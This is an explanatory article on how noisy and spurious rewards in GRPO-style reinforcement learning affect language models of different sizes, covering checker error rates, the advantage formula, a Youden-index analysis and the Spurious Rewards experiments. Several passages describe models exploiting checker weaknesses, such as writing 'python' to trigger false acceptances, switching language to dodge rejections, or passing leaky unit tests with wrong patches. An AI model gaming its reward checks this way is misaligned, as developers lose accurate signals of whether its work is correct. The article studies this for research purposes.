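# How Spurious Rewards Affect Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Across Language Model Sizes

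## Reinforcement learning with an imperfect checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) fine-tunes a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes an answer, the program compares it with an answer key or runs it against tests, and training makes rewarded answers more likely. The method spread after the Chinese company DeepSeek used it for its reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that RLVR, without prior fine-tuning on human-written solutions, raised one model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%.

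The checking program rejects some right answers and rewards some wrong ones. Researchers have also deliberately built checkers that make mistakes, to see how much the correctness of the reward matters. A reward is spurious when it has little, no or a negative relation to whether the answer is correct. It is harder to determine whether the effect of such rewards depends on a model's size than to determine what the effect is, because so much else changes with size.

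### One training step

In one problem from MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, each of seven islands independently has treasure with probability 1/5, and the task is to find the probability that exactly four of them do. The answer is 448/15625. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* to show a checker making a mistake, but it can illustrate a checker working correctly equally well.

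The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each problem, it first samples a group of complete answers, called rollouts. Cai and colleagues sample eight, DeepSeek-R1's training used 16 and DeepSeekMath's used 64. The prompt includes an instruction to put the final result in a box. The checker extracts the contents of the box and returns a reward of 1 if they equal the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

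GRPO then computes an advantage for each rollout, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of the eight rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. (Code that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule, lists this convention among the factors that affect the estimate.) If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that step. If only one of the eight is right, its advantage is +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always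 fails or nearly always solves, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out.

Finally, the algorithm updates the model, applying each rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative advantage. The final verdict therefore reinforces or discourages all the reasoning in a rollout, including both good and bad steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model behind the AIME result, went through 10,400 updates, each with 32 problems and 512 rollouts in total.

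Suppose one of the two correct answers is written as 0.028672. This equals 448/15625 exactly, but a checker that expects a fraction and compares text will reject it. The group then has one rewarded answer instead of two, and the advantage of the decimal answer falls from +1.73 to −0.38, so the training step makes a correct solution less likely. Cai and colleagues found this checker error in the output of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model with 7 billion parameters.

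Three more parts of the procedure come up repeatedly in experiments on wrong rewards.

Ratio clipping limits how much one batch of rollouts can change the model. The rollouts come from the model before the update, so GRPO weights each token by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, a correction that *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains. A token stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above 1 + ε, if the update is making the token more likely, or falls below 1 − ε, if the update is making it less likely.

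The KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, often the model from before this training began. The penalty is a coefficient times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and it is subtracted from the objective. The coefficient was 0.04 for DeepSeekMath and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the penalty.

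A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. It typically determines the order of the problems, the tokens the model samples and any coin flips in the reward. Two runs that differ only in their seed can end at different scores, sometimes very different ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment with a language model as the judge in which training collapsed on five of ten seeds.

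Results usually come as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Cai and colleagues estimate it from n = 16 samples per problem, c of them correct, as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two correct answers among the 16, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@8 is 77%. The gap matters because training can raise pass@1 simply by making the model give more often the correct answers it could already give occasionally.

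### How real checkers err

Rule-based maths checkers mostly make mistakes by rejecting correct answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to the 500 MATH-500 problems, Cai and colleagues' rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones.

Published error rates for these checkers can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The 52 rejections are 10.4% of all 500 items, including those the model got wrong. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) divides by correct answers only, which gives the strict false-negative rate. It found that common rule-based checkers reject 14% of correct answers on average, while more than 99% of the answers they accept are right. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a checker had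 rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The most frequent causes of these mistaken rejections were answers partly in words, formatting differences such as a missing space, and notation differences such as an interval where the key has an inequality. Unlike the 14%, the 38.5% is a share of rejections, so it depends heavily on how many wrong answers were checked.

These rejections also worsen the zero-advantage problem. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker found no correct rollout for about 50% of the problems. According to two stronger language models, the true figure was 35%. The model had produced a correct rollout for the remaining 15%, but those problems contributed nothing to the training step.

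Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and check the outputs, tend to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python exercises, has three tests per task, whereas its extended version, MBPP+, has roughly a hundred. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public code benchmarks in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong program. A wrong program that passes once passes every time, so the error doesn't average out over rollouts. *Kimi-Dev* (2025), on a model for software repair, gives an example from training. A model-written test for the Django web framework checked only one of the two places that needed checking, so an incorrect patch passed and was rewarded.

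Some test suites let through fewer wrong programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 patches that passed their tests but differed from the reference solution, and found four wrong, or 1.85%. That is a share of patches, whereas the audit counts tasks whose tests have any gap, however hard it is to find. The extended tests can also reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of the programs that the extended tests reject, and that on inspection only about half of those accepted programs were wrong.

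### Where wrong rewards come from

The experiments on wrong rewards use several quite different kinds, and results from one kind often don't carry over to another.

The crudest checker is a coin flip, which gives a reward of 1 or 0 regardless of the answer. In one well-known experiment, training with this reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, even though a model should learn nothing from random rewards.

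A checker with random errors reverses the true verdict at a fixed rate. Cai and colleagues, for instance, reward a random 10% of wrong answers and withhold the reward from a random 20% of right ones. Such noise weakens the true signal without removing it. In this example, the share of the signal that survives, J, is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7.

When the answer key is wrong, a checker that applies it correctly rewards the same wrong answer every time and never rewards the right one. Some keys are wrong by accident. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite faulty reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Researchers also deliberately build wrong keys from a model's own mistakes, but this is difficult, and in one such set 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were right.

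A format reward scores how an answer is laid out, such as whether the final result is in a box or the reasoning is inside the required tags. DeepSeek-R1's training combined a format reward with an accuracy reward, weighted equally. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trains on format and length alone, with no reference answers. Whether a format reward counts as spurious depends on the model, since a model that often omits the box will gain real accuracy from learning to use it.

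The remaining kind of error is tied to a feature that the model can produce. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic tasks in which the checker accepted wrong answers if they contained the word "python". A model can learn to write that word, but it can't learn to trigger an error that occurs at random. The model can exploit such a false positive if it produces the feature often enough at the start for training to reinforce it. A false negative can also depend on a feature, and the model may then learn to avoid that feature. For example, one model began answering in Chinese when the checker rejected answers in English.

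Naturally occurring errors fit these categories only roughly. The rejected decimal looks like random noise in a table of error rates, but the checker rejected it because of how the model wrote the answer, and a model could learn to write fractions instead. The hole in an MBPP test is consistent, but exploiting it takes a different program for each task, so there may be no single habit for the model to learn.

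### Size, capacity and base accuracy

Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, usually in billions (B). Base accuracy is how often the model solves the task before fine-tuning. The four models of Cai and colleagues show how far apart the two can come:

| Model | Parameters | Base accuracy on MATH-500 | Average over six maths benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
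| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 3B | 34.8% | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1.5B | 47.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7B | 52.0% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5B | 83.1% | 45.2% |

The most accurate model is tied for the smallest. It is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on solutions from its much larger R1. Within the Qwen2.5-Math family, the 7B model is more accurate than the 1.5B one, which is the usual pattern. Developers release a family in several sizes with broadly similar training data, and the larger models learn more from it. Increasing model size within a family therefore also raises base accuracy, the share of problems a model solves before any reinforcement learning.

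A capacity effect is a difference in outcome caused by the number of parameters, with model family, pretraining data and training procedure held fixed. Comparing the 3B Llama with the 7B Qwen can't isolate this effect, because the two companies trained their models on different text. Comparing the two Qwen2.5-Math models comes closer, but doesn't show how the extra parameters act. They might directly change how the model responds to a wrong reward, or they might only raise base accuracy, which would then account for the whole difference in outcome.

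Base accuracy could plausibly matter a lot. With the checker that rewards 10% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones, a model that solves half of its problems gets about 11% of its rewards for wrong answers. A model that solves one problem in 20 gets about 70% of its rewards that way. A right answer is still eight times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one in both cases, so the second model isn't necessarily learning the wrong thing, but it is learning from a very different mixture of right and wrong answers. An experimenter can change base accuracy without changing model size by using different problems. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 52.0% of MATH-500 and 5.8% of the 2025 AIME.

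### Three possible answers

A wrong reward harms a model if the model's final accuracy is lower than it would be under correct rewards. A large model can therefore finish well ahead of a small one and still have lost more accuracy. Under this definition, there are three possible answers to how harm varies with model size.

Wrong rewards may harm larger models less. The main argument is that larger models already produce more correct answers before this training, so even a noisy checker has more correct answers to reinforce.

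Alternatively, wrong rewards may harm larger models more, because finding and repeatedly exploiting a checker's weakness takes skill. Gupta and Joshi note that a model too weak to produce a trigger can't exploit it. Both this and the previous answer could be right if random errors mainly harm small models and exploitable errors mainly harm large ones. In that case, it would be a mistake to look for a single effect of size.

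Size may instead matter only through something else, such as base accuracy, pretraining data or the style of the answers. Huang and colleagues found that one rule-based checker rejected more correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones, but both groups contained a 7B and a 32B model, so size can't explain the difference. Gupta and Joshi report in their survey that Qwen2.5-7B still learned well when the checker reversed its verdicts on 40% of the questions, whereas the slightly larger Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Differences between model families can evidently be very large, and they are hard to separate from the effects of size in the existing literature, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a model use a Qwen model, and few of the 46 go beyond 32B parameters.

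## How a wrongly rewarded answer changes the model

In the treasure problem, two of the eight rollouts were right. A perfect checker gave each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Suppose the checker also accepts one wrong answer, 64/78125, which the model gets if it leaves out the 35 ways of choosing four islands out of seven. Three answers now earn a reward, so the mean reward rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.484. Each of the three gets an advantage of +1.29, and each of the other five gets −0.77.

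The miscounted answer's advantage has risen from −0.58 to +1.29, so the training step makes that answer more likely instead of less. The right answers still become more likely, but their advantage is a quarter smaller. GRPO gives the wrong answer the same advantage as each right one because it calculates advantages from the rewards alone.

More generally, if k of the G rollouts earn a reward, each of those gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. The effect of one false positive therefore depends on how many right answers are in the group with it:

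| Right answers among the eight | Advantage of each right answer, perfect checker | Advantage of every rewarded answer, one false positive added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | no update | +2.65 |
| 1 | +2.65 | +1.73 |
| 2 | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.77 |
| 6 | +0.58 | +0.38 |
| 7 | +0.38 | no update |

In a group with no right answer, a perfect checker produces no update, but a single false positive gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight, and the other seven answers get −0.38 each. This update can lower accuracy because it also takes probability from right answers that the model could have given but didn't sample, and because it changes parameters that the model uses on other problems. Moving probability from seven wrong answers to an eighth would not lower accuracy by itself.

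False negatives have the opposite effect. If all eight answers are right and the checker rejects one, that answer gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. So a false positive has its largest effect on problems the model rarely solves, and a false negative on problems it nearly always solves.

### The same checker at different base accuracies

Consider a checker that accepts a random 10% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one. In every 100 answers from a model with 10% accuracy, it rewards all 10 right ones and about 9 of the 90 wrong ones. The table compares this model with two more accurate ones:

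| Base accuracy | Share of rewarded answers that are wrong | Groups of eight with no right answer | Groups in which only wrong answers earn a reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 47% | 43% | 25% |
| 50% | 9% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 2.4% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

The last two columns assume that all problems are equally hard for the model, but their difficulty varies widely. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, sampled 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B on three sets of maths problems. In 65% to 67% of the groups, all eight answers got the same reward. If the problems had been equally hard, with the same average reward, the figure would have been 9% to 10%. A model with an average accuracy of 50% may solve some problems every time and others never, so it will produce groups with no right answer much more often than the 0.4% expected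 with equally hard problems. The shares in the second column depend only on average accuracy, so differences in difficulty don't affect them.

A small model can therefore lose more accuracy than a large one trained with the same checker because it starts out less accurate, even if capacity itself has no effect.

### Deriving J

At 10% accuracy, nearly half of the rewarded answers are wrong, but this share doesn't determine the direction of learning. What matters is how much more a right answer earns on average than a wrong one. Let $f_+$ be the false-positive rate and $f_-$ the false-negative rate. A right answer earns $1-f_-$ on average and a wrong answer earns $f_+$, so the difference is

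$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

Statisticians know this quantity as Youden's index, a measure of how well a diagnostic test separates the sick from the healthy. If the model solves a problem with probability a, the average reward over all its answers is $m = f_+ + Ja$. Subtracting this average and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, gives the expected advantages:

$$\text{right: } \frac{J(1-a)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{-Ja}{\sigma} \qquad \text{with } \sigma = \sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

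The false-positive rate affects both numerators only through J. Giving every answer the same bonus raises the group's mean by that amount, so the bonus cancels when the mean is subtracted. As long as J is positive, right answers have a positive expected advantage and wrong answers have a negative one, even if most of the rewarded answers are wrong.

The standard deviation brings base accuracy back in. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that random errors multiply the expected update by J times the ratio of the standard deviation under perfect rewards to the standard deviation under noisy ones. The table applies their formula to two checkers, both with J = 0.9, and gives the strength of the update relative to a perfect checker:

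| Base accuracy | Checker accepts 10% of wrong answers | Checker rejects 10% of right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 69% | 94% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 94% | 80% |

False positives weaken learning most in the inaccurate model, and false negatives weaken it most in the accurate one. The formula is exact only for very large groups. In groups of eight, the same calculation gives 82%, 90% and 92% for false positives and 91%, 90% and 85% for false negatives, so the contrast is smaller but has the same direction. The contrast disappears in Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because the factor is then J at every accuracy.

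### From one update to a whole training run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when these updates accumulate. They treat each problem as a slot machine with several arms, where an arm is a "reasoning mode", a recurring way of solving the problem or getting it wrong. They then replace the randomly sampled groups with their averages, which physicists call a mean-field approximation. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong mode, accuracy changes at the rate

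$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,a^2(1-a)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction. Accuracy rises towards 100% if J is positive and falls towards zero if J is negative. At J = 0, it has no systematic tendency to move. Random rewards are an example of J = 0, so the 21.4-point gain from coin flips in Qwen2.5-Math-7B needs an explanation from outside this theory.

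Rad and colleagues predict that when J is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change the final result. At J = 0.5, for example, they expect training to take roughly twice as many steps.

The factor $a^2(1-a)^2$ makes learning slow when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. Even with a perfect checker, a problem at 10% accuracy improves about 4.6 times more slowly than one at 50%, so wrong rewards don't cause this slowdown. At exactly zero accuracy the model never improves, because it produces no right answers for training to reinforce.

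Rad and colleagues also find that when J is positive, the correct solution method that was most common at the start gradually crowds out the other correct methods. Training can therefore raise pass@1 while reducing the variety of solutions, which matters for pass@k at large k.

### The code-generation experiments

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the unit tests, treated the results as correct, and flipped them at chosen rates. Each setting had five training runs of 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

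| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The signs match the prediction, but the speeds match less well. According to the equation, a checker with J = −0.1 should lower accuracy slowly because the signal is weak. Instead, the model lost nearly all its accuracy in the same number of steps that gained it only two or three points at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest this is partly because a failing model may write longer answers. The training software gives zero reward to answers over the length limit, and these extra false negatives lower J further.

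Of the two settings with J = 0.3, the one whose checker makes only false negatives scores 1.4 points higher, or about eight validation problems. Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives do more harm than false negatives at equal J. They connect this to how the error rate shrinks late in training, but their formulas imply the opposite. The remaining error falls as 1/t² if the checker makes no false negatives and only as 1/t if it makes some, so the checker with false positives should do better in the long run.

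The model's low starting accuracy is a more plausible explanation. At 12.8%, the theory's formula gives an update 2.3 times as strong under the false-negative checker as under the false-positive one. In groups of eight answers, the ratio is only about 1.25, because a checker that rejects 70% of right answers leaves nearly three quarters of the groups with no reward. Both figures are rough because they treat all problems as equally hard. If this explanation is right, the ranking should reverse in a model that already solves most of its problems. That would matter in practice, because Gupta and Joshi rely on the original result to defend rule-based checkers, which mostly err by rejecting right answers.

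Evidence from real test suites is mixed. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tracked the share of false positives during training in three model families, using tests that were too lenient but still had a J well above zero. For such tests, the theory predicts that false positives should die out rather than multiply. Their share didn't grow in any family, but it drifted down in only one. In the other two it stayed flat, even when training continued to twice its original length.

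### When a delay becomes a loss

Training runs end after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning can mean a worse final model. How much worse depends on how often the model solved the problem at the start. With a perfect checker, the training that raises a model's success rate on one problem from 10% to 50% would raise its rate on another from 50% to 90%. With the checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers, Rad and colleagues' equation gives 36% and 89% after the same number of steps, which is 14 points lower on the harder problem and about 1 point lower on the easier one. These figures assume large groups, so they probably overstate the contrast for groups of eight. More training would shrink both losses.

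In the code-generation experiments, the model trained on noisy rewards (J = 0.7) finished 2.2 points behind the one trained on perfect rewards. The experiments can't show whether longer training would have closed this gap, and Rad and colleagues leave the question open.

A KL penalty can make the accuracy lost to noisy rewards permanent. The penalty pulls the model back towards its starting point while the reward pushes it away, and accuracy settles where the two balance. Noise weakens only the reward's push. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a fixed penalty and a positive J, the final accuracy is lower under noisy rewards than under correct ones, however long training continues. It is still higher than the starting accuracy. Rad and colleagues derive a similar balance point, which equals the starting accuracy when J = 0 and is lower when J is negative.

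The proven loss can be very small. For example, a model might start with 10% accuracy on a problem and be trained with a checker that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. With DeepSeekMath's KL coefficient of 0.04, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final accuracy of practically 100% with or without this noise. The noise matters only when the coefficient is much larger. At 0.5, final accuracy is about 65% with noise and nearly 100% without it.

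Noisy rewards may do more harm in real training than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes the model can find the best compromise on each problem separately, whereas real problems share parameters. Even so, when noisy rewards lower accuracy under an ordinary penalty, too few training steps may well be a bigger cause than the penalty.

### Errors that depend on the answer

All of these results assume that the checker's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right or wrong. Cai and colleagues explicitly assume that the two error rates are the same for every problem and every answer, and that each flip is independent of how the model sampled the answer. They also note that real checkers violate this assumption, for instance when a stock phrase makes a language-model judge more likely to accept an answer.

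Xin measured the correlation between errors made by one set of rule-based checkers. Within a group of eight answers it was 0.53, so the eight carried about as much information as 1.7 independent answers. The correlation was strong for answers containing fractions, square roots or intervals and close to zero for answers with units. Part of it may arise because some problems are harder than others, an effect Xin didn't try to separate out. Whatever the cause, a larger group won't average out these errors as it would independent ones.

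The effect depends on which answers the checker gets wrong. If it rejects all eight right answers in a group because of their notation, the group gives no update, and the model only misses a chance to learn. A wrong answer key does more harm because it rejects every right answer and accepts one wrong answer. This makes J negative on that problem, even if J is close to 1 on average. Since the equation applies to each problem separately, it predicts that the model will get worse at that problem.

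Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of reward errors that depend on the answer. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) supply part of such a theory in *Honesty Is a Race*. They consider a model that chooses between two kinds of answer and is trained using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the model chooses one kind with probability h, the expected push toward that kind is proportional to h(1 − h) times the amount by which its average reward exceeds the other's. Training therefore favours the kind with the higher average reward, but only while the groups of sampled answers are likely to contain both kinds.

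Training can favour wrong answers even when J is high. Suppose the checker rejects a random 20% of right answers and always accepts one kind of wrong answer, which makes up a tenth of the model's wrong answers. The false-positive rate is 10% and J is 0.7, the same as with random errors at those rates. But this kind of wrong answer always gets a reward of 1, while right answers average 0.8, so training favours the wrong answers. As these answers become more common, the false-positive rate rises, and J falls to −0.2 once all wrong answers are of this kind.

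A low error rate at the start of training does not guarantee a good outcome. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), one checker accepted numerical answers within an interval around the true value. Cutting off one side of the interval lowered the initial false-positive rate but worsened the training outcome, probably because the remaining errors all pushed the model in the same direction.

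## The gains from random and incorrect rewards, and whether they were real

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported the gain from coin-flip rewards that the theory leaves unexplained. Coin-flip rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.4% to 70.8%, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it further. They gave the same rewards to ten models of 1.5B to 8B parameters, so their results also provide evidence on whether such gains depend on size. Other researchers have since objected that the starting score was too low and that the model had already seen the test problems.

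### Five rewards for one model

Shao and colleagues trained with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of maths problems with reference answers. Each step used 64 problems with 16 rollouts each and no KL penalty, and training lasted 300 steps. Only the reward differed between these runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which all started at 49.4%:

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Final accuracy on MATH-500 | Gain in points |
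| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | The answer matches the key | 78.5% | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer matches the most common of 64 answers sampled before training | 76.5% | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | The answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 73.5% | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 70.8% | +21.4 |
| Format | The response contains a non-empty box | 63.2% | +13.8 |

Most of the rewards produced large gains within 50 steps, while the coin-flip reward took longer. The coin didn't have to be fair, since rewarding each answer with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001 eventually gave similar accuracy, even though at 0.001 only about one group per step contains any reward. A reward that was always 0 changed nothing. Shao and colleagues attribute the random-reward gain to ratio clipping, which can favour whatever the model already tends to do.

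The gains from incorrect labels are harder to explain with the theory. Shao and colleagues kept only the training problems whose majority answer was wrong, then rewarded that answer. J is negative on those problems, so accuracy on them should fall. Accuracy on other problems can still rise, and Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why it did. Many wrong labels are close to the right answer, so the reward reinforces mostly sound reasoning. An answer can also match a label only if the checker can extract it, so the reward partly acts as a format reward. The choice of problems may have helped too, since the model had fewer right answers to lose where its most common answer was wrong.

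The reported gains changed between versions, so differences of a few points between the rewards shouldn't carry much weight. In May 2025 a post by co-author Nathan Lambert, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* (Interconnects), gave +15.8 for random rewards, +19.8 for format and +24.6 for ground truth. As the paper changed, the format reward's gain fell to 16.4 and then 13.8, leaving it below the gain from random rewards. The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* still reports +21.4 for random rewards and +29.1 for ground truth.

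### Smaller models and other families

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved under all five rewards, but with random rewards it began to improve only after about 100 steps and gained just 4.9 points on AMC, another set of American competition problems.

Shao and colleagues also tested the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which lack the extra mathematical training. Format rewards and incorrect labels clearly raised the accuracy of both. Random rewards did so less reliably, and Shao and colleagues say that smaller models are less likely to benefit from them. They conjecture that larger models retain more knowledge from pretraining that spurious rewards can bring out.

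This is their main claim about size, and it rests on two pairs of Qwen models. In both pairs the larger model also had much higher base accuracy (49.4% versus 36.2% for the Math models, and 41.6% versus 3.0% for the general ones), so the comparison can't separate the effect of capacity from the effect of base accuracy.

Differences between model families were much larger. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, gained significantly only from correct rewards and stayed roughly flat under spurious ones. OLMo2-7B-SFT, the same model after fine-tuning on example answers, lost accuracy under the format reward and the incorrect labels. The four Llama models, from Meta, mostly stayed flat or got worse under spurious rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from correct rewards and majority votes, so it could learn when the reward was informative.

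Results for models of 7B to 8B parameters range from a gain of more than 20 points to a loss. The two Llama Instruct models, 3B and 8B, come closer to isolating the effect of size because both started at 36.8%. But neither benefited much from spurious rewards, so comparing them can't show whether size affects the gain in model families that do benefit.

### Code reasoning

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it had no way to run the code. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, predicted its output as 10.816653826391969, and then gave the correct answer, 3√13. Shao and colleagues call this "code reasoning" and detect it by searching for the word "python" in the answer.

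For this model, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy of 49.4%.) Other models used code less successfully or not at all. The last column shows what happened when Shao and colleagues made each model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", without any training:

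| Model | Base accuracy | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Change from the Python sentence, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | −19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | none | – | 3.0% | +10.0 |
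| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | none | – | 36.8% | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8% | none | – | 36.8% | −28.6 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | none | – | 9.0% | −1.2 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | −2.8 |

The two Qwen2.5-Math models resemble each other more than Qwen2.5-Math-7B resembles Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size. Whether code helps seems to depend on what a model learned in pretraining rather than on its size.

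Training with spurious rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B use code more often. Most rewards raised the share of responses containing code to about 90% within 15 steps, while random rewards raised it gradually to 95.6%. By step 150 of the random-reward run, accuracy had risen from 23.9% to 69.0% on problems where the model had switched from words to code, but had fallen from 61.2% to 57.8% on problems it had answered with code all along. Most of the gain at that point came from the switch to code. Correct rewards also increased code use at first, but code use later declined as the model got better at reasoning in words.

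Incorrect labels reduced the use of code in Qwen2.5-7B, and code was the less accurate style for that model. The same type of reward therefore changed code use in opposite directions in two 7B models, and both became more accurate.

Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing "python", the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but incorrect labels helped as much as before on MATH-500. Rewarding answers for not repeating themselves also improved the two Qwen2.5-Math models. Evidently, training could correct several faults in these models without information about which answers were right.

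### Was the starting score too low?

If a change of style accounts for the gain, a better prompt might produce the same gain without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this objection after examining seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the scores before training were well below those in official releases or standardised evaluations. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, they cite 64.3%, about 15 points above Shao and colleagues' figure. An unsuitable prompt, sampling temperature or length limit can lower a score, as can a program that fails to find the answer in the model's response.

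One reply was that 49.4% is plausible because Qwen's developers reported only 55.4% for this model even with four worked examples in the prompt, though they tested it on the full MATH test set rather than the 500 problems in MATH-500. A more serious reply is that a better evaluation might raise the scores before and after training equally, leaving the gain unchanged. Settling this would require testing both versions of the model with the same improved evaluation.

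Shao and colleagues' own work on prompts partly does this. Their default prompt puts an instruction to reason step by step and box the answer in the system prompt, the part of the input that precedes the user's message. Moving almost the same instruction into the user's message, as a project called SimpleRL-Zoo does, raised the untrained model's accuracy from 49.4% to 63.2%, the same accuracy the model reached after 300 steps of training with the format reward.

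The untrained model scored even higher, 68.8%, when Spurious Rewards put a paragraph of Latin placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum") before each problem, which the paper calls a spurious prompt. The score improved only partly because the answers were easier to extract. With the default prompt, the checker could read 78.9% of the answers. If the unreadable ones had been right as often as the readable ones, accuracy would have been about 63%, still well below 68.8%.

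The next table measures each final accuracy, still obtained with the default prompt, against three starting points:

| Reward | Gain over the default prompt (49.4%) | Gain over the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt (63.2%) | Gain over placeholder text (68.8%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ground truth | +29.1 | +15.3 | +9.7 |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | +13.3 | +7.7 |
| Incorrect label | +24.1 | +10.3 | +4.7 |
| Random | +21.4 | +7.6 | +2.0 |
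| Format | +13.8 | 0.0 | −5.6 |

The last column is a harsh test because its random prompt worked unusually well, and the team reports that not every random prompt helps. The middle column is fairer. It still compares different prompts before and after training, but the model reached similar final accuracies when Shao and colleagues trained it separately with the default prompt, a "Math Problem:" prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt, starting from 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%. A better prompt therefore raised the starting accuracy much more than the final accuracy, which suggests that it reduces the gain from training.

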